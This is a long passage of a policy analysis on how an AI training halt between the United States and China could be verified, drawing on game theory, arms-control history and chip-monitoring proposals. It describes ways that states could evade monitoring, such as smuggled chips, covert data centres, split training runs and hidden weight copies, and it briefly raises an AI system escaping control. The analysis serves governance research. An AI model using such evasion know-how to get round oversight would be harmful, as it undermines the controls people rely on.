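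Whether that is enough depends on the game. In the second payoff table, a state only had to believe its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back, so it did not need the monitor. In the version of the RAND example with a shared cost of 1.7, it had to be 94 per cent sure. The weak monitor leaves it about 85 per cent sure and the strong one about 98 per cent, so only the strong one would make restraint worthwhile.

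Several weak checks can be as informative as one strong check if they are independent. If the monitor with a 32 per cent chance of detecting cheating finds nothing in six independent rounds, the probability of cheating also falls to about 2.4 per cent. But if the monitor missed a data centre because nobody knew it existed, it will probably miss it in every round, and repeating the check adds almost no information.

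Hidden progress inside companies creates the same difficulty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that agree to develop no faster than safety research allows. Each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay. The agreement fails however short the delay is if the danger of racing is low enough, and it can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other sees it. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

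Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the firms, such as METR's, could shorten the delay, and they think the model may also apply to the United States and China. But the evaluators would help only if their findings reached the other side, and when METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic, the company decided what METR could publish.

### What the rival believes about one's own side

A state that intends to stop may still face a race if its rival is convinced that it never will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster, even if both are rational and would rather stop together. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending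 on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate levels of trust, some improvement in monitoring can make an immediate halt unstable. If each firm would learn quickly that the other had stopped, it can risk continuing for a while and wait for the other to stop first. Once monitoring becomes fast enough, a firm gains too little by waiting, and the immediate halt becomes stable again.

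The result may not apply exactly to states, because they could resume after a halt. But the positions that Bessent and China's state broadcaster took in September show the same temptation to wait.

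## Why inspections that reassure one state can expose the other

A state watching from outside may never be able to detect 90 per cent of a rival's cheating. Detecting that much would probably require the rival's help, such as access to data centres, records of chip use, or instruments on its territory. Governments have refused such help even when they had no violation to hide, because inspectors also see things that would be useful in a war.

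Arms control, as the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin used the term in 1961, covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. Because the partners remain potential enemies, each has to assume the other will use whatever it learns. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that such cooperation does not depend on trust or good relations. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, negotiated their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at a tense time. States need only judge that the other side also sees a benefit in cooperating.

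### Enough to reassure, but not enough to attack

Arming is expensive, so rivals should usually prefer an agreement that gives them the same outcome for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why they seldom make one. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it.

In the model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to stop it from arming. (A version in which both can arm gives similar results.) Without an agreement, the first state arms, since greater strength would win it better terms in a dispute. The second state tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. An agreement spares both states the expense of arming or the damage of war. The second state can share what it saves with the first as a reward for compliance, and withdraw the reward if it catches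 the first state cheating.

Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose one round of secret work costs 1 (k) and has a 10 per cent chance of producing the new weapon (λ). The saving from the agreement (S) is 10, and the cheat would be 40 better off with the weapon than if caught (G). To deter cheating, the rival then needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded (τ). If G is 80, it needs at least 67 per cent.

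If satellites, spies and intercepted messages can catch that minimum share of cheating, the states can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to admit inspectors, who might learn where to aim missiles or how weak its other forces are. If they learn enough, their government would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Suppose this happens once monitoring catches more than 50 per cent of cheating, so that 50 per cent is the maximum. When G is 40, any level between 22 and 50 per cent is acceptable to both states. When G is 80, the minimum is above the maximum, so no agreement is possible even though both states would be better off with one.

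Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. A state that detects cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, because its rival would have armed anyway. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that breakout from an AI treaty would be too easy. But the model assumes that a cheat gains only a little before its rival can react. In an AI halt, the honest state would also need to be able to restart as quickly as the cheat. If its engineers had left or it had deleted its models, the agreement would have weakened it.

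Inspectors need to see more when the forbidden item is small, quick to make or similar to something legal. To check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, they would visit a few large plants, but checking a ban on making that material into bombs could take them to many military bases. A limit of zero weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would matter more. An inspection does more harm at a military base, where many secrets are close together, than at a civilian company's site in an open society.

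### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could states check compliance from outside? | Did inspections seem safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | No | No agreement |
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Washington and London naval treaties |
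| Land and air forces between the world wars | No | No | No agreement |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | No | No | No agreement |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes | Not needed | SALT I |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | No | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Yes | INF Treaty |

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it had hidden work from inspectors before, and they discovered some of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. As a result, only very intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States.

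At the same time, Washington was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

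Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the inspectors could endanger the regime. If an AI agreement treated refusal as a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it would need to offer the accused state a safer way to prove its innocence. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off between reassuring one state and exposing the other. That is harder to establish, since some American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

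Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Allied supervisors in defeated Germany had already shown that such inspections could work. But Britain refused them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if inspections revealed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government that had exaggerated its progress in AI might keep inspectors out for the same reason.

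Early in the Cold War, both superpowers recognized that inspections that reassured one side could expose the other. The CIA wrote in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but also expose more American secrets. In 1964, Moscow rejected the inspections Washington wanted for a freeze on missiles and bombers, and American officials privately decided they could not accept such inspections at some of their own factories either. By 1972, the two sides could count each other's launchers by satellite but not each other's missiles, so SALT I limited launchers.

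The smaller missiles later covered by the INF Treaty travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably track them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it would have to admit Soviet inspectors to its own most sensitive plants. American engineers found a narrower method for a Soviet factory that built both a banned missile and a similar permitted one. As Coe and Vaynman explain, the two missiles had second stages of different sizes, which an X-ray device at the factory gate could measure without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganization.

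These cases are good evidence that very different governments worried about the trade-off and that it influenced what they signed. They do not establish how often it is decisive. There are only a few of them, although Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. There were also other obstacles to agreement. The 1964 freeze would have locked in an American lead in numbers of weapons, which gave Moscow another reason to refuse. Washington also sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would reject them.

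### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses two properties, identified by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, to judge how hard an agreement on AI would be to inspect. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much the monitoring would expose.

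Missile silos are easy to inspect because they are large, stay in one place and have no other use. Biotechnology is hard to inspect because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although Daley also blames politics, including disputes over export controls and biodefence. Nuclear energy falls between the two. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy, so many governments have accepted inspectors there.

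A large AI data centre is easier to find than a fermenter because it holds thousands of advanced chips, needs a great deal of power and cooling, and depends on a few specialized suppliers. But a single data centre may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the army. To confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. From the answers, inspectors could also learn how quickly the state could mobilize computing power, which sites did secret work and how a leading company trained its models. Anthropic cited a similar fear of helping competitors when it removed evidence from METR's public assessment.

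Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and widely integrated, the worst combination for arms control. They were considering limits on military uses, which would require inspectors to work out what each system was for. A halt in training would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would only have to establish whether anyone was training a model.

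### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections in principle, they have to agree on how many are enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this question when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system, and the governments came close to a treaty in 1960, according to Goodby's history of US arms control policy. But seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three visits a year in August 1960, when Washington wanted 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961 and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

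Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, tried to base the number of inspections on evidence. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) recalled telling a Soviet deputy foreign minister in late 1962 that inspectors should visit one in five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which implied 12 visits, while American scientists' higher count implied up to 20. Dean said that better instruments might reduce the number to eight or ten, but the minister would accept only two or three. Dean replied that this would really mean one, because Washington would always want to keep at least one in reserve.

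By February 1963, Washington was asking for seven visits a year and Moscow was offering no more than three. Suppose that six of 60 unidentified events in a year are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 54 per cent chance. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events and should do better. Whether 54 per cent is enough depends on how much a few undetected tests would matter and how much a cheat would fear exposure. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that Washington, by asking for only seven, had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections.

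The three governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The governments signed a treaty only 21 days after talks opened in Moscow, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an account based on interviews with diplomats. They avoided the dispute by still allowing underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only the largest training runs and leave out research that is harder to see.

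In her history of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, Nancy Gallagher treats such disputes as partly political. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false alarm rates, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but it was unclear how practical this would be. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments over what size of hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

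Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight. They argue that if inspections revealed no secrets, governments could accept whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious politicians demanded. That would satisfy honest sceptics, but not opponents who want no agreement and can always ask for more. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes a related trap, in which supporters of arms control assume that other states cannot accept any agreement that has enough support at home. In Putnam's terms, they assume that the two win-sets do not overlap.

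### When better analysis also means better spying

AI could help inspectors by searching satellite images and sensor data far faster than people can. But in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that it could also make agreements less likely. An inspected state wants limits on what a monitor collects and some proof that the monitor respects them, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control". A fixed camera can offer this because the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector offers less, because nobody can stop a person from looking around or check what they remember. With AI analysis, the inspected state cannot tell what its rival might infer from a harmless-looking detail, and the rival will not want to reveal how its software works.

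Daley describes how the fear of spying could reinforce itself. In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size, and records of chip use help show whether they comply. Over time, those records could also reveal how often a company runs experiments and how reliable the country's computers are, especially if the rival combines them with satellite images, power data and hiring records. The inspected state therefore releases less, and its rival becomes less sure that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Technically better monitoring can thus make agreement harder. Stored records add to the fear because a future AI system may extract secrets from them that no present system can.

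Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they did not need to see would not be enough. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could be filterable against a hostile state.

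The INF Treaty gives some reason for optimism. Its X-ray device was a filter of this kind and helped turn a failed negotiation into a treaty, so better monitoring does not have to set off the cycle that Daley fears. Cryptographic checks might serve as a similar filter for data centres by proving how an operator had used its chips without revealing the details of the work. But even the X-ray device caused friction, as the Soviet side later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

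Training a leading model is also conspicuous, so monitors can learn a good deal before they ask to enter a facility. But this advantage may not last. Daley warns that better algorithms could let a training run below the agreed limit produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. An operator could also split a run among several sites, or make an existing model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer.

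A broader halt could reduce what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones, but the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. States face a similar choice with AI. If a pause leaves existing systems running, inspectors have to check data centres busy with commercial and military work. If the two states switched off whole data centres instead, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were idle. That would reveal much less about how either country uses AI, but both would lose the services those data centres provide.

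## How a halt in AI development could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable AI, leave existing systems running and admit each other's inspectors, the inspectors would need something they could observe. Trained models and new algorithms are easy to hide, since a model fits on a few hard drives and a person can remember an algorithm, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips for months. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organization's scientific advisers, therefore identifies computing hardware as one of the most promising things to verify. States could control where the chips go, or redesign them to help monitor or limit how they are used.

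Most proposals follow roughly the same steps. Each state declares its chips and sites, and its rival checks the list against sales records and visits the sites. Inspectors determine what the declared chips are being used for, while intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips. The two governments then have to resolve any suspicious findings before they wreck the agreement.

### Counting the chips

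Each state would declare to its rival the location of its data centres and the number and type of chips in each. This declaration would be of little use until someone checked it. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start at the factories. They would add up the chips shipped, subtract those that have worn out, and compare the remainder with what they find at the declared sites.

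Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology method in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. Alternatively, a chip could report its own location by exchanging signals with servers at known places, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. This needs no visits but gives only a rough position. Anyone who extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies can also make it appear to be somewhere else, so the method probably needs better-protected chips than those now in use.

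Chips that companies have already sold are the weak point in verifying a halt. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents (range 395,000 to 570,000). An H100-equivalent is as much computing power, from any chip, as one H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest, more than half of the median, is inferred from smuggling assumed to have gone undetected.

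Even a small error in such a count could hide a large training run. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, and operators might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, 16,000 of them could carry out 10^26 operations in six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that only two publicly available models had been trained with more than that by April 2025. If a country had two million of these chips, an inventory that was 99 per cent complete would miss 20,000, enough for such a run.

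Outsiders made both of these counts of China's chips from incomplete records. Under an agreement, chipmakers would have to open their customer records and each government would search its own territory, which should narrow the range a good deal. Some doubt would remain, because a government planning to cheat could help find most of its smuggled chips and keep quiet about the rest.

### What the declared chips are doing

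Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", which resembles a financial audit. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips have run, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours could not add up to a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. That is enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations, half of the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so the unexplained hours from two such months would be enough for a prohibited run.

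To check a job, inspectors can re-run part of it on a computer they trust and compare the results. They need few checks to catch large-scale cheating. If an operator has falsified 1 per cent of its records, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If it has falsified only 0.1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies an idea from cryptography: a state that wants to cheat and stay in the agreement has to escape detection every time, because inspectors only have to catch it once. But re-running a job can expose secret code and data to whoever controls the computer. Scher and Thiergart want a computer that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

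Inspectors could learn much less and still make training difficult by restricting how fast data can move. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but have only a very slow connection to the outside. If that connection carried 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to get through. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to read any code. A monitoring device would itself have to be secure, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of this research suggests that it could be easier to make than a leading AI chip because it has less work to do. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,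 a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

However, engineers are getting better at training over slow connections. The developers of the model Covenant-72B compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 training steps. With the same figures and ten seconds per step, training the trillion-weight model over the slow connection would still be possible, but about ten times slower. Nobody has shown that the technique works at the scale of a leading model.

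*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding standard for checks meant to allow models to be used but not trained. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-run enough of the output to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent. The paper's author knew of no prototype that had done any of these. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack's memory took about 24 hours and apparently left some of it untouched.

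### Sites that nobody declared

None of this helps with a building that inspectors don't know about. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use the arms control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access from the suspected state. Satellite images, for example, can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two data centres, one in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, with what companies and officials had published. Some of the announcements did not match the images, so satellite images are a useful check on declarations.

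A data centre is harder to detect when its location isn't already known. Sixteen thousand Nvidia H100 chips would draw roughly 22 megawatts with their cooling, no more than some factories use, and a state could put them inside an existing industrial building. Public information is also limited. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, and that its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they are unlikely to disclose how much.

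Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a state could divide a training run among many ordinary-looking sites. They suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, since several groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on one large run.

A covert project also needs engineers, builders and an electricity supply, and any of the people involved might talk. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Interviews are also more intrusive for people than checks on machines, and employees will say little if they expect their government to punish them.

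### Settling a suspicious result

Most alarms would have innocent causes. Chips break or get lost during repairs, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. If inspectors made 1,000 checks a week and one in a thousand gave a false alarm, they would have 52 false alarms a year. A state that was cheating could therefore blame a real alarm on a faulty component.

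Inspectors could begin with the least intrusive step, asking the operator for the records of the hour in question. If a device on the network has already stored a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, the inspectors can tell whether the operator has handed over the original. If doubts remain, they could repeat the calculation, interview the staff and finally search the site. An agreement would have to set a deadline for these steps and define when an unresolved doubt counts as a violation.

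AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents an optimistic case that simple methods would be enough. It proposes inspectors who work alongside employees, as they do in nuclear power plants and banks, with the right to question staff and examine equipment. Their presence would make it very hard for an operator to carry out an unapproved training run. The argument is convincing for declared sites, where the inspectors would be, but much less so for ruling out covert sites.

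### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart consider what an agreement might prohibit and how to check each prohibition. Baker and colleagues instead identify six sources of evidence, or "layers": security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance, and because the layers would fail for different reasons, several together would cover each other's gaps. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions do not extend to small experiments.

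Despite their different approaches, both teams expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, and both regard most of the technology as unfinished. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues think people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but expect states to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

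Some of the remaining problems are basic. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers still have to establish whether the light signal that a network tap diverts to inspectors would need amplifying, and whether factories could make enough taps that can handle the traffic.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Available now | Needs access to every declared site |
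| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available now | Unclear success against loyal conspirators |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Training methods that communicate less |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it | Must resist tampering by a state |
| Network taps | Demonstrations and pilots still needed | Unsolved engineering and manufacturing problems |
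| Security features inside chips | Years of research | Users must trust the supplier, and may have to replace old chips |

Scher and Thiergart gave the two-year estimate in November 2024. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* still put the technology for mutual monitoring one to two years away. A later post on *Plan A* said work was partly under way on equipment that would limit existing data centres to running finished models. These forecasts seem to start from when someone funds the work, so governments that wait for a crisis to fund it would have to rely on inspectors and informants.

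On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from both countries. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think verification could widen the range of risks on which China and the United States can cooperate. Negotiators would first have to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For a halt, one such claim might be that a named site ran no training job above 10^24 operations in March. The paper treats verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary.

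Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity. They expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. They also want both sides to be able to trust the research. That seems sensible, because neither army is likely to accept a monitoring device that only the other country's engineers have examined.

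### A draft agreement for a long halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI designed their agreement for a halt that might last decades. They deliberately set its training limit low, at 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, so the agreement would prohibit both companies from repeating those training runs.

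Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the point at which a training run needs approval, and about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24. One such group therefore poses little threat to the main limit, but 300 working together could reach it in six days if slow connections did not delay them.

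At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, mainly to see whether operators were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips would later reduce the number of inspections. The United States and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement, and each would keep its own means of checking the other.

The draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. I expect violations of this ban to leave the least evidence.

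Enforcing a halt on AI research would depend largely on interviews, informants and researchers' fear of prosecution, because the research may need only a few chips and a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they accept that new development methods could weaken it and that inspections might expose secrets.

### Plan A and its covert project

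In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. They stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, then let development continue under a capability ceiling that they raise together.

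The plan assumes that each government can locate at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, write that large data centres that a state could declare hold about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

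China is assumed to hide the rest. Its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The plan's developers estimate that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived only a year or so after the halt, but about half of the 200 million would have gone to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. If progress depended on computing power alone, the project would need 200 years to do one year of that research. An estimate of just over ten years therefore already assumes that the project gets a great deal of help from better algorithms.

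How much a covert project would gain from outside research is uncertain. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends making almost all AI research public so that outsiders can criticize safety claims. It roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would then leak to covert projects. Keeping researchers and auditors inside a sealed site might reduce this to 14 per cent. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

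The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also includes an option to ban all large-scale AI research, much as MIRI proposes. Declarations and physical inspections could enforce the ban without giving the rival digital access to any data centre, so it would expose fewer secrets than Plan A. But hidden chips would be more dangerous, because a covert project would only have to catch up with open projects that had stopped advancing, whereas under Plan A they continue to advance. In principle, 500,000 H100s could carry out 10^24 operations in less than an hour and a half.

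### Whether training compute still measures capability

Limits on training compute are useful only if they stop dangerous models. In 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which suggested that leading models would soon be far above the older thresholds. But in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

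A threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order used for reporting, would have missed those models. MIRI's limit is 100 times lower, so Kaplan's account does not show that it would have missed them too. But that limit would become weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 10^26 today.

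A halt should slow this improvement, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But governments would have to lower the limit from time to time, and each reduction would bring more small sites under inspection.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example with reinforcement learning. Much of that computation looks like ordinary use because the model is attempting tasks, so an inspector who checks only for conventional training could miss it. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run but expect that agreements may later have to cover improvements made after it.

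Governments could instead limit capability directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this approach by defining the pace of AI by when systems reach a given level of capability. Governments would need reliable tests, access to each other's models and some assurance that they were testing the right ones. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. A compute limit is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before a dangerous model exists.

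### Showing that a system is off

A shutdown requires different evidence. Anyone can see that a public service has gone offline, but its operator may still be running the model privately. If the whole data centre is off, inspectors can confirm that the chips draw no power. If the data centre is still doing other work, they have to show that none of its chips is running the withdrawn model.

To verify a halt, inspectors could require the operator to register a fingerprint of every model it is still allowed to use. They would then choose outputs at random and try to reproduce them with the registered model. An output from the withdrawn system would probably not match. Alternatively, models could run inside a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced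 state. Both methods cover only the chips that inspectors are monitoring.

Stored copies are much harder to rule out. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The drive needs no electricity in storage, so satellites and power meters cannot detect it.

The best remedy is to control copies from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. In Plan A, the sites where companies develop AI can send out only about a megabyte a second. Someone could still send out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days at that rate, so the plan also relies on a public record of everything sent. These measures would have to be in place before training finished, and inspectors would have to make sure that the owner obeyed them too. They were therefore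 too late for the models that companies had already trained by December 2026.

Control of chips limits what a state can do with a hidden copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need at least 13 of them, which is just within MIRI's limit of 16. A single copy would be of little use to an army that needed thousands, and 16 chips could not train a successor in any reasonable time. But if the danger is that the system itself escapes control, even one copy may be an unacceptable risk.

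Chips could also be designed to need the rival state's permission to run. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which American chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. Each government could then switch off the other's declared chips by withholding the messages, without relying on anyone's assurances, but smuggled chips that lack the mechanism would keep working.

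## How quickly cheating must be detected

Discovering a secret training run does little good if the cheating state has already used the new model to gain a lasting advantage. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, it has considered a treaty verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if inspectors miss small violations.

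The standard allowed considerable uncertainty. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited each superpower to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) reported that US intelligence could count missiles in silos with near certainty but was much less sure about mobile missiles in storage. The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute Moscow's figures for stored missiles, and judged only that Moscow had no large programme to hide several hundred or more. Officials still called the treaty effectively verifiable, partly because the Joint Staff saw little military significance in the kinds of cheating that seemed possible. The committee's own confidence depended heavily on the collapse of the Soviet Union.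 The Joint Chiefs declined to specify how many hidden missiles would matter, though the committee would have preferred that they did.

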